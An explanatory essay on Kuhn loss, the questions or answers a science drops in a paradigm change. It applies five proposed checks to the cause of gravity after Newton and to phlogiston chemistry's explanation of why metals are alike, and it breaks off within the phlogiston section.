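# Kuhn loss: how scientific fields drop questions and answers, and how to tell when it has happened

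## What a Kuhn loss is and how to check for one

A Kuhn loss is a question or an answer that an older scientific framework had and its successor lacks. The idea comes from *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962) by Thomas Kuhn, an American physicist who turned to the history and philosophy of science. Kuhn concluded from the history of science that a field could come out of an upheaval with better theories and still lack an explanation it used to have, or reject a question it used to work on. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn*, the common view before him was that science adds new truths to old ones, gets closer to the truth, and occasionally corrects a mistake. On that view, a field that changes its theories gives up only errors.

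After Newton, physicists came to accept gravity as a basic property of matter and stopped asking what caused it, so that question was lost. After Lavoisier, chemists gave up phlogiston, a supposed ingredient common to all metals, and lost their answer to why metals resemble one another, although the resemblance remained.

Claims of Kuhn loss are easy to make but hard to settle. To judge one, we need a little of Kuhn's vocabulary, a clear idea of what should count as a loss, and a way to check for one.

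### Paradigms, normal science and revolutions

Kuhn's word for a framework is "paradigm". He used it loosely in 1962, then separated two meanings in a postscript dated 1969. The narrow meaning is a concrete solved problem that scientists use as a model for solving others. The broad meaning is everything a scientific community shares in its work, including these model solutions and its beliefs, values and techniques. The broad meaning is the useful one for studying losses, so in this report "paradigm" means the shared theories, model solutions, methods and standards that guide a scientific community's work.

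Kuhn calls research that solves puzzles inside an accepted paradigm "normal science". He gives the example of astronomy after Newton. Newton had derived Kepler's laws of planetary motion by ignoring every attraction except the one between each planet and the sun. Since the planets also attract each other, his results fit the observations only approximately. Euler, Lagrange, Laplace and Gauss took Newton's laws for granted and did some of their best work on improving the fit.

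For Kuhn, a puzzle has a solution that someone clever enough can expect to find, and rules about what counts as a solution. A jigsaw made up of random pieces from two different boxes is not a puzzle, because it may have no solution. Pressing problems such as finding a cure for cancer or a lasting peace are often not puzzles either. A paradigm gives its community a way of choosing problems, and the community tends to reject the rest. Kuhn says scientists reject problems as metaphysical, as belonging to another discipline, or as too problematic to be worth the time. He adds that these include many problems the field had previously treated as standard, and that a paradigm can cut a community off even from socially important problems if its members cannot state them with the tools they have. A field can therefore drop a question without anyone having answered it or found anything wrong with it.

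For Kuhn, a scientific revolution happens when a community replaces all or part of its paradigm with an incompatible one. It usually begins with anomalies, which are results that the best people in the field repeatedly fail to fit into the existing paradigm. Researchers lose confidence in it, rival proposals appear, and one of them eventually wins over most of the community. A revolution can be small. When Röntgen discovered X-rays, astronomers could add them to what they already knew, while physicists who worked on radiation or cathode rays had to rebuild part of their subject.

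In the postscript, Kuhn admitted that his definitions were circular. A paradigm was whatever a community shared, and a community was whoever shared a paradigm. He proposed identifying the community first, through its members' training, journals, conferences, circulated drafts and citations, and then looking at what they had in common. He expected the smallest communities to have perhaps a hundred members. Anyone looking for a Kuhn loss needs to work in the same order, because if "the field" is defined as the people who accept the new paradigm, it is trivially true that the field no longer asks the old question. Kuhn also dropped his earlier idea that only mature sciences have paradigms. He now thought that rival schools in an unsettled subject have them too, though not the kind that guarantees a steady supply of solvable puzzles.

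The last term is "incommensurability", the lack of a common measure between two paradigms. In *Kuhn-Loss, Persuasion, and Incommensurability Again*, the philosopher Lydia Patton separates two forms that Kuhn had run together. Statements in one paradigm may not translate into the other, and methods that are routine in one may not be available in the other. The usual example of the first form is "mass", which is constant in Newton's physics but can turn into energy in Einstein's. Another mismatch matters more for Kuhn losses: the two camps often disagree about which problems a good theory has to solve. If they agreed, they could compare their theories by counting solved problems. Since they do not, Kuhn wrote, every debate between paradigms involves the question, "Which problems is it more significant to have solved?" He did not conclude that paradigms cannot be compared, and he said so more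 plainly in later work.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Revolutions* (2009) reports that hardly anyone who studies science today accepts Kuhn's model of scientific change in all its details. The idea of a Kuhn loss is still fairly sound even if parts of the model are wrong, because it requires only that a community once asked or explained something, that its way of working changed, and that the question or explanation did not survive the change.

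### What Kuhn said goes missing

Kuhn makes the general case in the ninth chapter of *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*. Scientists learn a paradigm's theories, methods and standards together, so a new paradigm tends to change what the science is about as well as what scientists believe. Some old problems pass to another science, and others are labeled "unscientific". Problems that once seemed trivial, or that nobody had thought of, can become models of important work. Kuhn rejects the idea that these changes always replace worse standards with better ones, mainly because some of them were later reversed. Twentieth-century physicists and chemists took up problems that their eighteenth- and nineteenth-century predecessors had stopped treating as part of their science.

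Kuhn states the loss most exactly three chapters later, where he writes that the move to Lavoisier's chemistry meant a loss "not only of a permissible question but of an achieved solution". These are separate losses, because a field can lose a question it never solved. Kuhn immediately adds that the loss in chemistry was not permanent.

In the final chapter, Kuhn generalises that new paradigms "seldom or never possess all the capabilities of their predecessors", but they usually preserve a great deal of the most concrete part of past achievement and allow further problems to be solved. Scientists are unlikely to adopt a new paradigm unless it seems to resolve a well-known problem that nothing else can, and promises to keep a relatively large part of the problem-solving ability they already have. Losses occur despite this caution, and some go beyond particular questions. After a revolution,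 a community often works on a narrower range of subjects, becomes more specialised, and finds it harder to talk to other scientists and the public.

Kuhn also thought that scientists, the people best placed to notice the losses in a revolution, "tend to be peculiarly blind" to them. The winners of a revolution naturally see the outcome as progress, and they write the textbooks. By Kuhn's account, science students work mainly from textbooks until their third or fourth year of graduate study, so they meet the old paradigm, if at all, as a series of steps towards the present one. There are exceptions. Charles Midwinter and Michel Janssen's *Kuhn Losses Regained* (2012) describes a 1932 physics textbook that discusses a loss in its own subject at length. Still, Kuhn's point is a reason to go back to what the earlier scientists wrote, and not to treat a working scientist's sense that "we did not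 lose anything there" as strong evidence.

Physicists can object that if a new theory contains the old one, it is hard to see what could have been lost. *The physicists philosophy of physics* (2024) argues that empirical knowledge survives a change of theory because the new theory has to account for the observations that scientists used to test the old one. General relativity would have interested nobody if it had failed to agree with Newtonian gravity where Newtonian gravity worked. The separate theories of electricity and magnetism remain as limiting cases of the theory that united them.

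Kuhn had dealt with an argument of this type in 1962. If we add to the laws of relativity the condition that speeds are small compared with the speed of light, (v/c)² ≪ 1, we can derive equations of the same form as Newton's laws. Kuhn answers that these are not really Newton's laws, because their symbols still stand for Einstein's space, time and mass. A defender of Newton's theory might respond by restricting it to the phenomena and the degree of precision for which there was already evidence. Restricted in this way, the theory has never been refuted. But the same restriction would save any theory that was ever applied successfully, including phlogiston theory. It would also prevent scientists from relying on a theory where they had not already tried it, and most research consists of doing that.

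These are good points about whether one theory contains another, but they are much weaker evidence that anybody lost anything. As Kuhn himself remarks, a driver can safely act as though the universe were Newtonian. He later conceded much of the point. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on Kuhn reports that he clarified his view: a new theory must keep nearly all of its predecessor's power to solve quantitative problems, though it may lose some power to explain things qualitatively. If that is right, the physicists' objection is correct about predictions but does not address other kinds of loss. Anyone searching for Kuhn losses should therefore expect to find few lost predictions, and should look at explanations and at questions that people have stopped asking.

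### The name, and what it should cover

Kuhn described the phenomenon without naming it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on revolutions traces the standard term, "Kuhn loss", to a 1971 article by Heinz Post, a philosopher of science at Chelsea College in London. Stephan Hartmann (2002) explains in *On correspondence* that Post believed an acceptable new theory accounts for the well-confirmed part of the one before it, and used that principle to argue that Kuhn losses do not occur.

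Writers since then have used the term for several different things. The fullest list comes from Paul Hoyningen-Huene's 1993 study of Kuhn's philosophy, which Hartmann quotes. It has four kinds of loss:

- the ability to explain certain phenomena "whose authenticity continues to be recognized";
- scientific problems themselves;
- breadth, as the field of research narrows and its members specialise;
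- ease of communication with outsiders.

Midwinter and Janssen define a Kuhn loss more tightly, as roughly an empirical or theoretical success of an earlier theory that does not carry over to the theory that replaces it. This definition works well for lost answers, but it leaves out good questions that a community drops without ever having answered them, because there was no success to carry over. Kuhn plainly meant to include such questions when he wrote of losing a permissible question.

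Patton uses the term more broadly, for the discarding of "previously standard beliefs". She takes the phrase from a passage in which Kuhn says that scientists gain explanatory range only by giving up some earlier beliefs or procedures. But replacing a paradigm with an incompatible one always means giving up beliefs, many of which deserve to go, so this definition makes every revolution a Kuhn loss. It therefore can't help someone who wants to find out whether a field lost anything in a revolution, because the answer would always be yes.

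It is therefore better to keep the narrower use, in which a Kuhn loss is a missing question or a missing answer. A false belief that a field has corrected does not count. Narrower scope and poorer communication are real, but they are not Kuhn losses in themselves. A field can become more specialised without dropping any question, for instance by splitting into two specialties that divide the old questions between them. When a question or an answer has been lost, narrower scope and poorer communication count as part of the harm.

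### Five checks

This list summarizes points that Kuhn and his critics make in different places. None of them presents the points as a test.

1. Did the old field treat the question as legitimate? The evidence is in the papers, textbooks and standard problems of the time. A question that only one or two people cared about, or that a later admirer thinks the field ought to have asked, does not qualify.
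2. Did the old field have an accepted answer, and how good was it? If there was no accepted answer, the most the field can have lost is a question. If there was one, it matters whether the answer did any work, such as predicting something or tying several facts together, or whether it only put a name to the problem.
3. Did the new field stop asking, and on what grounds? Kuhn's three reasons are a useful guide to what to look for, and sometimes there will be no stated reason at all. A question is dissolved, rather than lost, if someone showed that it took for granted something false or empty. It has moved if another specialty is still pursuing it.
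4. Does the field still recognise the phenomenon? This comes from the first item on Hoyningen-Huene's list. Nobody owes an explanation for something that turned out not to happen.
5. What did the loss cost, and did anyone later make it good? The cost may be a practical ability, a line of research that stalled, or some of the narrowing that Kuhn described. When a later framework brings the question or the answer back, that is a recovery.

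The historical record can show whether people asked a question in 1850, but it is harder to say how good their answer was, because that depends on who is judging. Hartmann points out that Post's analysis leaves out what Hoyningen-Huene calls the "loser's perspective". Supporters of the old theory can point to successes that the new theory does not reproduce, while supporters of the new theory may deny that those were ever successes. Post himself admitted that the successful part of an old theory can look smaller from the standpoint of the new one. Since neither side's word should settle the matter, the fairest course is probably to judge the old answer twice, once by the standards and evidence of its own day and once by what scientists know now, and to report both results where they differ.

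Deciding how much a loss matters also takes judgement. Simon Saunders (1993), in *To What Physics Corresponds*, is broadly on Post's side, but he concedes that one can always find some theorem, conjecture or explanation with no exact counterpart in the later theory. He concludes that a bare list of such items proves little until someone says which are significant and why. That seems right, since establishing that a loss occurred does not show that it outweighed the gains.

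The mechanical ether is a good test case because Kuhn and Saunders both discuss it and the checks give conflicting results. Nineteenth-century physicists who took light to be a wave assumed that it must travel through a material medium, which they called the ether. According to Kuhn, designing a mechanical model of the ether was a standard problem for many of the ablest of them, so the question was legitimate. When James Clerk Maxwell published a theory of light that gave no account of the medium, many physicists at first rejected it for that reason. But they found the theory hard to do without, and in the early decades of the twentieth century they gave up trying to design the ether. Light and its behaviour in empty space remained real. So far, this looks like a Kuhn loss.

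Abandoning the ether looks much less like a Kuhn loss once we ask how good the old answer was. Saunders argues that no mechanical model of the ether ever proved satisfactory. If one had succeeded and physicists had then discarded it along with the ether, there would be a case, on the face of it, for a Kuhn loss. Instead, they gave up a strategy that had not produced a solution. Physicists still use the mathematics of continuous media, which they had hoped to apply to the ether, for light and electricity in ordinary materials.

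That rules out a lost answer. It is harder to say whether physicists lost a question. A material medium would define a state of absolute rest, so motion through it should be detectable, but repeated attempts to detect it failed. This is good evidence that the question, at least in its mechanical form, rested on a false assumption, and on balance "dissolved" seems the right description. Kuhn was less sure, because space in modern physics has some properties similar to those physicists once gave the ether, and he thought part of the old problem might one day return.

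## The cause of gravity after Newton: showing that a question was dropped

Most natural philosophers of the later seventeenth century held that one body could move another only by touching it. They explained nature by the size, shape, position and motion of small particles, an approach historians call the mechanical philosophy. They were reacting against the scholastics, the university followers of Aristotle, who said that a stone fell because its "nature" drove it towards the centre of the universe. The mechanical philosophers considered this a play on words. According to *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, Molière expressed their attitude when he ridiculed a doctor who said that opium puts people to sleep because of its "dormitive potency". Many scientists preferred to say that the round particles of opium soothed the nerves they moved among. The mechanical philosophers called any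 quality that nobody could reduce to moving particles "occult" and gave it no place in science.

This strict rule was also useful. If particles act only by contact, physicists need to know what happens when they collide. Descartes posed that problem, and Huygens, Wren and Wallis made progress on it. Newton then used their results in his laws of motion. So people who asked what pushed a falling stone wanted a kind of explanation that had recently worked elsewhere.

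### Weight as a push

Descartes published his mechanical account of weight in 1644. He denied that empty space was possible and held that fine matter filled the heavens, swirling in huge vortices. One vortex carried the planets around the sun, and a smaller one surrounded the Earth. Anything moving in a circle tends to fly outwards, and in his account the fine matter moves faster than a stone, so it tends outwards more strongly. As it moves out, the stone has to move down to take its place, because no gap can open up.

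The Dutch physicist Christiaan Huygens saw that a whirlpool turning about a single axis pushes things towards that axis, so a stone dropped in Paris would not fall towards the centre of the Earth. In his *Discours de la cause de la pesanteur* (1690), he had the fine matter circulate around the Earth in every direction. He calculated that it must move 17 times as fast as a point on the equator for its outward tendency to match the weight we observe. To demonstrate the effect, he put bits of sealing wax in a round vessel of water, spun the vessel and then stopped it. The water kept turning, but the wax dragged on the bottom and drifted to the middle.

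Vortices also explained why the planets all go around the sun in the same direction and in nearly the same plane, as they would if a single current carried them.

### What Newton's law gave and what it left out

Newton's *Principia* (1687) did not use the current. Newton's law, in modern notation, states that any two bodies attract each other with a force F = Gm₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. With this law and his laws of motion, Newton could work out the paths of planets and comets and explain the tides.

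Newton argued against vortices in the *'General Scholium' from the Mathematical Principles of Natural Philosophy*, an essay he added to the book's second edition in 1713. A planet sweeps out equal areas in equal times as its distance from the sun changes. For a vortex to carry it this way, the fluid at distance r would have to circle the sun in a time proportional to r². But the orbital periods of different planets grow as r^(3/2), and the fluid cannot match both patterns. Comets are a further problem because they move freely through every part of the heavens on elongated orbits, which Newton thought no vortex would allow.

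In the same essay, Newton admitted that he had not found the cause of gravity. He did know that this cause penetrates to the centres of the sun and planets without losing any force, and that it acts on a body according to how much matter the body contains. Mechanical causes usually act according to surface area, since a push has to land on a surface. Newton declined to guess further. "I frame no hypothesis," he wrote, and "to us it is enough, that gravity does really exist" and follows the laws he had given.

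Newton also had no physical explanation for the planets' shared direction and plane. He thought mere mechanical causes could not have produced such regular motions and attributed them to "an intelligent and powerful being". A follower of Descartes could fairly complain that this was a step backwards.

### The dispute over innate gravity

Newton did not believe that matter attracts other matter by its own nature. In the *Original letter from Isaac Newton to Richard Bentley*, dated 25 February 1693, he told Bentley, a clergyman preparing lectures against atheism for the press, not to ascribe that view to him. If gravity were "innate inherent & essential to matter", bodies could act on each other through a vacuum with nothing to convey the force. Newton called this "so great an absurdity" that no competent philosopher could believe it. He thought gravity must have an agent, but left his readers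 to consider whether it was material or immaterial.

Part of the best-known passage in this letter comes from Bentley. In a letter written a week earlier, transcribed by the Newton Project, Bentley called it inconceivable that "inanimate brute matter" should affect other matter without contact, unless by "a divine impression". Newton repeated most of this with approval, but replaced the divine impression with "something else which is not material". That wording suggests an immaterial cause, though a few lines later he called the question open.

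In public he was more guarded. MathPages' *Lesage's Shadows* quotes Query 31 of his *Opticks*, which says that what he calls attraction "may be caused by impulse, or by some other means unknown to me". In other queries, which he added when he was about 75, he put the cause in an ether, a thin medium filling space. According to the historian Herbert Butterfield, quoted in *gravity is a tendency to move to where the ether is rarer*, this ether is less dense near the Earth and least dense near the sun, and bodies move to where it is less dense. MathPages mentions a suggestion that Newton added these queries only to appease his critics. It is hard to be sure, but Butterfield thought that at one time Newton favoured the idea privately too.

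Roger Cotes, the editor of the *Principia*'s second edition, went further than Newton in his preface to that edition. According to a summary by James Clerk Maxwell, quoted in Merz's *The Astronomical View of Nature* (1906), Cotes argued that we learn from experience that all bodies gravitate, just as we learn that they are extended, movable and solid, and that gravity therefore has as good a claim as those properties to be essential to matter. Maxwell adds that as Newton's philosophy spread through Europe, Cotes's opinion became more common than Newton's.

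Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz attacked this position in his letters of 1715 and 1716 to Samuel Clarke, a friend of Newton's. Leibniz argued that if bodies attract each other at a distance with nothing in between, the attraction is either a perpetual miracle or a scholastic occult quality. Clarke agreed that attraction without any intermediate means would be a contradiction. But he thought the means might be invisible, intangible and not mechanical, and could still be called natural if it acted regularly. Both men therefore thought that something must convey gravity, but they disagreed about whether it had to be a mechanism.

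Newton was open to Leibniz's charge because he had made the same one against the scholastics. An article for the Institute of Art and Ideas (2023) quotes him as saying that to explain a thing's effects by an occult quality "is to tell us nothing". He defended himself by saying that he had given laws for gravity and had never offered gravity as its own explanation. That defence works for Newton but not for Cotes's followers.

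### Kuhn's account and the record

Kuhn agreed with Leibniz that innate gravity was an occult quality, in the same sense as the scholastics' "tendency to fall". In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* he says that physicists who accepted the *Principia* at first treated explaining gravity mechanically as one of their most challenging problems. They found no such explanation but could not do without the *Principia*. By the middle of the eighteenth century they had almost universally accepted that gravity was innate, and the question of its cause "was therefore banished from science". Kuhn calls this a reversion to a scholastic standard, but says he does not mean a decline.

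Kuhn thinks it was good for research. By the 1740s, electricians could talk about the attractive "virtue" of the electric fluid without being ridiculed. Once they studied electrical action at a distance for its own sake, they could recognise charging by induction, in which a charged body affects another without touching it. They had previously attributed such effects to electrical "atmospheres" or leaks in the laboratory. Benjamin Franklin's analysis of the Leyden jar, an early device for storing charge, depended on the new view. Chemists who believed that substances attract each other with different strengths set up experiments that nobody had imagined before. Kuhn considers the later work of Lavoisier and Dalton incomprehensible without the results of those experiments.

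The general direction of this account seems right, but "almost universally" is too strong. According to eCampusOntario's *Newtonian Worldview*, scientists on the Continent accepted Newton's theory only around 1740, after they confirmed its prediction about the shape of the Earth. That leaves about ten years for nearly all of them to accept innate gravity as well. Leonhard Euler, perhaps the leading mathematician of the century, did not accept it, and in the 1740s he was explaining gravity by the pressure of an ether.

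Newton's letters to Bentley, in which he called innate gravity absurd, were first published in 1756, according to Todayinsci. Most people who accepted innate gravity before then could not have read them, which may have helped Cotes's view spread.

Kuhn also conflates two attitudes that had different effects. A physicist can believe that gravity has no cause, or can leave the cause open and still do the calculations. Researchers in electricity and chemistry needed only the second attitude, which Newton had recommended in the General Scholium. Georges-Louis Le Sage of Geneva is a counterexample, because he worked on chemical affinity without believing that any attraction was innate. His 1758 essay for a prize at the academy in Rouen tried to explain both affinity and gravity by the impact of tiny particles.

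### Le Sage's theory, step by step

Le Sage's explanation of gravity is the best test of whether the question survived, because it was a serious answer that physicists argued about for well over a century. Newton's friend Nicolas Fatio de Duillier had the same basic idea in 1690, but it remained little known. Maxwell explained Le Sage's version in his article "Atom" for the ninth edition of the Encyclopædia Britannica (1875).

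Suppose that very small, very fast particles fly through space in all directions. A body on its own is hit equally from all sides, so it stays where it is. If a second body is nearby, each shields the other from some of the particles, so each is hit less on the side facing the other. The extra hits on the far sides push the two bodies together without any attraction between them.

The inverse-square law follows from the size of the shadow. A second body with cross-section A₂ at distance r covers a fraction A₂/(4πr²) of the sky as seen from the first body. If we double the distance, it covers a quarter as much sky and blocks a quarter as many particles. The push on the first body is also proportional to its own cross-section, A₁, so the force is proportional to A₁A₂/r².

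This gives a force that depends on area, whereas gravity depends on mass. Newton had pointed out this difficulty, and Le Sage had an ingenious way around it. He supposed that the solid atoms in a body are extremely small compared with the gaps between them, so that nearly all the particles pass straight through. The atoms then hardly ever shade one another, and their total area is proportional to the amount of matter. Maxwell compares a body to a swarm of insects seen against a bright sky. Two thin swarms block almost the same amount of light whether or not one is behind the other, which would not be true of thick swarms. Astronomers can check this during a lunar eclipse, when the Earth is between the sun and the moon. The pull on the moon does not noticeably change, so even the sun and the Earth must stop only a tiny fraction of the particles.

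The theory fails because the particles must lose energy when they hit matter, and that energy has to go somewhere. If they bounced off at full speed, the rebounding particles would exactly fill in the shadow and the force would disappear. The particles must also move far faster than the planets, or they would slow the planets down, so Maxwell took their speed to be at least thousands of millions of feet per second. He concluded that maintaining the weight of a single pound of matter would use at least a million million foot-pounds of energy every second, or more than a million million watts. If any appreciable part of this turned into heat, the whole material universe would be white-hot within seconds.

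Henri Poincaré made the objection more precise in 1908 by combining it with drag. The particles hit a moving body harder from the front than from behind, so they resist its motion. If S is the total surface of the Earth's molecules, ρ the density of the medium that the particles form and v their speed, then on Poincaré's figures the drag is proportional to Sρv and the attraction to S√ρ·v. The drag divided by the square of the attraction is therefore proportional to 1/Sv. The strength of the attraction is known, so the drag can be small only if Sv is large. But S is at most one ten-millionth of the Earth's surface, because Laplace had shown that gravity loses no more than that fraction of its strength in passing through the Earth. The particles must therefore travel at least 2.4 × 10¹⁸ times as fast as light. The heat they produce is proportional to Sρv³, and it would raise the Earth's temperature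 by 10²⁶ degrees every second.

Defenders of the theory tried to get rid of the heat. Lord Kelvin suggested that the particles might carry the energy away as vibration or rotation. Maxwell replied that the bombardment would still heat ordinary matter, because the energies of the particles and the molecules would tend to even out. Others replaced the particles with waves. Hendrik Lorentz found in 1900 that waves would produce an attraction only if matter kept absorbing energy from them, and he gave up the idea.

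### Banished, or pushed to the margin?

Physicists were still proposing causes of gravity, and carefully refuting them, more than 150 years after Kuhn says the question was banished. *Gravity in the Century of Light*, a conference abstract on Le Sage, says every generation of physicists has tried to fit gravity into its own worldview, often by reducing it to something more fundamental.

But this was a minority interest, and the people who pursued it knew that. Maxwell wrote in the Encyclopædia Britannica that gravitation had gradually come to seem "an ultimate fact" rather than something to explain. He apologised for giving Le Sage more space than he seemed to deserve, partly excusing himself by saying that no other theory of the cause of gravity was developed enough to attack or defend. If the cause of gravity had still been a standard problem, physicists would surely have developed more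 theories of it in the nearly two centuries since the *Principia*.

The reasons for the neglect were mostly practical. Merz observes that in exact science the deeper philosophical questions disappear once mathematics gives researchers clear paths to follow and the prospect of definite results. Newton's law did that very well, unlike the search for a cause. Euler, who wanted a mechanical cause, told Le Sage he would rather confess his ignorance than accept such strange particles.

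Immanuel Kant did argue that the question was a mistake. Any particle that takes up space needs a force to hold its parts together, and the impact of other particles cannot supply it, because those particles need holding together too. So at least one attraction must be basic. This is a good objection to the idea that contact explains everything, but it does not show that gravity is the basic attraction. Physicists who kept looking for a cause evidently did not think it settled the matter.

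On balance, "pushed to the margin" describes what happened to the question of gravity's cause better than "banished". Nobody could get far in physics by working on it, but people could still raise it in a respectable place. Frans van Lunteren's *Eighteenth-Century Conceptions of Gravitation* and *Gravitation and Nineteenth-Century Physical Worldviews* (1988) are specialist studies of this history.

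### Does general relativity answer the question?

Kuhn says that Einstein "succeeded in explaining gravitational attractions". In general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915, matter and energy curve space and time. A falling stone follows the straightest path available through curved spacetime, and no force pulls it. The theory's central equation is

G_μν = (8πG/c⁴) T_μν,

where the left-hand side describes the curvature and T_μν describes the matter and energy present.

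A fair way to judge Kuhn's claim is to check whether general relativity explains what Newton said any cause of gravity must account for. Newton could not explain these properties himself. In general relativity, gravity reaches the centre of a body undiminished because spacetime is curved there too, and matter does not screen it off. All bodies fall in the same way, whatever they consist of, because spacetime determines their paths. The inverse-square law holds to a very good approximation where gravity is weak. Changes in gravity travel at the speed of light, so there is no instant action across empty space, an idea Leibniz objected to.

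But general relativity does not explain why matter curves spacetime, or why it curves it by the amount it does. Physicists still have to measure the constant G, as they did in Newton's theory, and the field equation is as much a basic law as Newton's was. If someone asked what makes matter bend spacetime, as Leibniz asked what causes gravity, a physicist would have to reply, like Newton, that it is enough that it does.

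Some people also doubt that curvature is a cause. The physicist Steven Weinberg, in his 1972 textbook *Gravitation and Cosmology*, treated the geometry as little more than an analogy and gravity as a field comparable to the others in physics. The philosopher Harvey Brown, in *Physical Relativity* (2005), objects to the picture of spacetime as a set of grooves that guide bodies, because the motion of freely falling bodies follows from Einstein's equation and the grooves aren't needed to explain it. Neither rejects the predictions of general relativity, but both dispute the usual account of what it has explained, which makes Kuhn's "succeeded" look a little too confident.

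The old question of what causes gravity is open again in its broadest form. In 1995 Ted Jacobson derived Einstein's equation from the laws of heat by assuming that the entropy of a horizon is proportional to its area. Entropy roughly measures how many microscopic arrangements are compatible with what we see. Erik Verlinde proposed in 2010 that gravity is an "entropic" force, like the pull of a stretched rubber band, which contracts because its molecules have more possible arrangements when it is short. In 2025 Daniel Carney and colleagues built quantum models in which Newton's law arises in this way from a large collection of simple systems, and described experiments that could distinguish some of these models from standard quantum gravity. In the same year Ginestra Bianconi derived gravity from an entropy that compares the geometry of spacetime with the geometry that matter induces. No experiment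 has confirmed any of these ideas, but physicists now treat the question as a normal research topic.

### The verdict of the five checks

1. The question was legitimate. Descartes and Huygens worked on it, and Newton and Leibniz both thought that gravity needed a cause.
2. There was an accepted answer on the Continent, and its quality depends on who is judging. In its own day, the vortex theory gave an intelligible cause of weight and explained why the planets circle the same way in nearly one plane. But it could not be reconciled with Kepler's laws or with comets, and by present knowledge it is simply false as an account of gravity.
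3. Most physicists stopped asking because they could make progress without an answer. Nobody had shown that the question was empty, so they did not dissolve it. It did not clearly move to another specialty either, though a few physicists kept working on it.
4. Scientists never stopped recognising the phenomena. Bodies still fall, and the planets still share a direction and a plane.
5. The cost was small. It is hard to name anything that physicists could not do because they neglected the cause of gravity, and Einstein's route to general relativity went through electromagnetism and the mathematics of curved spaces, not through Le Sage's particles. General relativity is a partial recovery. It brought the question back and answered much of it, though not with the push that the mechanical philosophers wanted.

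The cause of gravity is therefore a lost question, if "lost" means neglected by most of the field for about 150 years. It is a poor example of a lost answer, because the old explanation of weight was wrong. A better candidate is the vortex explanation of the planets' shared direction and plane of orbit, which Newton gave up without a physical replacement. Physicists replaced it much sooner. By the end of the eighteenth century, Laplace was explaining the same facts by supposing that the solar system had formed from a rotating cloud.

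## Why metals are alike: testing whether phlogiston chemistry lost a real answer

Kuhn's main example of a lost answer comes from chemistry. Metals are shiny, most of them bend or flatten under a hammer without breaking, and they conduct heat and electricity well. Their ores have much less in common. Mid-eighteenth-century chemists attributed the resemblance among metals to phlogiston, and their nineteenth-century successors had no explanation to replace it.

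### Metals as compounds

The German chemist Georg Ernst Stahl (1659–1734) named phlogiston and established it in chemistry. In his theory, anything that burns contains phlogiston and gives it off as it burns, producing heat and light. Wood and oil are rich in it, and so is charcoal, which burns away almost completely.

Stahl applied the same idea to metals. When roasted in air, most metals turn into a dull, crumbly powder that chemists called a calx. Stahl treated this as a kind of burning in which the metal loses its phlogiston. To get the metal back, one has to put phlogiston back, and the obvious source is something that burns. This made sense of what smelters had been doing for thousands of years when they heated ore with charcoal. The two reactions are

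metal → calx + phlogiston

calx + phlogiston (from charcoal) → metal

Stahl described a small-scale version of the second reaction. Melted tin forms a skin of ash, but stirring in a little oil, resin or animal fat turns the ash back into tin. Any of these will do, because they all supply the same ingredient.

Phlogiston chemistry explained why metals are alike by treating each one as its own kind of earth combined with phlogiston. On this theory, copper and lead differed because their earths differed, but all metals contained the same phlogiston, which gave them their lustre and malleability. They lost both properties when they lost their phlogiston. According to Allchin, in *Rekindling Phlogiston*, the theory also connected minerals with plants and animals, which chemists had earlier considered wholly distinct. Kuhn adds in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* that it accounted for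 the acids that form when carbon and sulphur burn. It also explained that air in a closed vessel shrinks when something burns in it because the phlogiston spoils the air's elasticity.

### What Lavoisier put in its place

Antoine-Laurent Lavoisier turned this analysis upside down. As *Modeling Changing Scientific Concepts with Complex Networks* (2026) explains, the two sides disagreed about which substances were compounds. For Stahl's followers a metal was a calx plus phlogiston, while for Lavoisier a calx was a metal plus oxygen:

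metal + oxygen → calx

calx + charcoal → metal + carbon dioxide

On this account charcoal adds nothing to the metal. It only carries off the oxygen.

Lavoisier's best-known evidence was that a calx weighs more than the metal it came from, as it should if the metal has gained something. This did not settle the matter, because many phlogiston chemists accepted that a metal takes something from the air and held that it gives off phlogiston at the same time, as the philosopher Hasok Chang points out in *The Hidden History of Phlogiston*.

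An experiment by the English chemist Joseph Priestley shows how hard it was to decide between the theories. In 1783 Priestley thought that inflammable air, which we call hydrogen, was phlogiston itself, and predicted that it would turn a calx into metal. He heated lead calx in the gas with a large burning lens and got lead. Lavoisier replied that the hydrogen must have combined with oxygen from the calx to form water, which Priestley had missed because he had collected his gas over water. Priestley repeated the experiment over mercury and found the water. But Henry Cavendish could explain this too, by treating hydrogen as water with extra phlogiston and oxygen as water without its phlogiston. In 1784 he concluded that phlogiston explained all the phenomena "at least as well as Mr. Lavoisier's" theory.

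Kuhn says that few contemporaries hesitated for more than a decade before preferring Lavoisier. Richard Kirwan, the leading defender of phlogiston, gave it up in 1791, according to *Richard Kirwan a [united] Irish man of science in Europe* (2024). Chang thinks the conversion was slower and less complete than Kuhn suggests, and lists two dozen chemists and natural philosophers who held out, looked for a compromise or raised new objections. Some, such as Humphry Davy, did most of their work after 1800. The phlogiston explanation of why metals are alike therefore probably faded over several decades.

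In Kuhn's account of the loss, Lavoisier's reform "ultimately did away" with chemical principles, the few basic ingredients thought to give substances their qualities. Explaining those qualities had been a recognised task of chemistry, but for much of the nineteenth century a theory's failure to explain them no longer counted against it.

But Lavoisier himself kept at least one principle. He thought that oxygen made acids acidic, and its name means "acid-generator". He was so confident that he expected chemists would eventually extract oxygen from muriatic acid (now hydrochloric acid), which contains none. So he had no objection to explaining a shared property by a shared ingredient. He couldn't explain the likeness of metals this way because he had classified them as simple substances, which have no ingredients. The table he and three colleagues published in 1787 lists 17 metals among its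 55 simple substances.

This suggests that chemists stopped asking why metals are alike as a side effect of adopting the new classification. Nobody had to argue that it was a bad question. It was a sound one, because metals do resemble one another, even if they don't share an ingredient as the old answer assumed. By the third of the five checks, chemists therefore lost the question rather than dissolving it.

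### Was phlogiston more than a name?

Chemists had reasons to believe in phlogiston that did not depend on the resemblance of metals. This made their explanation of that resemblance better than the one Molière's doctor gives for opium, which is that it causes sleep because it has a sleep-inducing power. They could transfer what they took to be phlogiston from one body to another and predict which materials would restore a calx to metal. Priestley, for example, correctly predicted that hydrogen would. According to Allchin, the resemblance between electric sparks and fire even led chemists to turn calxes into metals with electricity.

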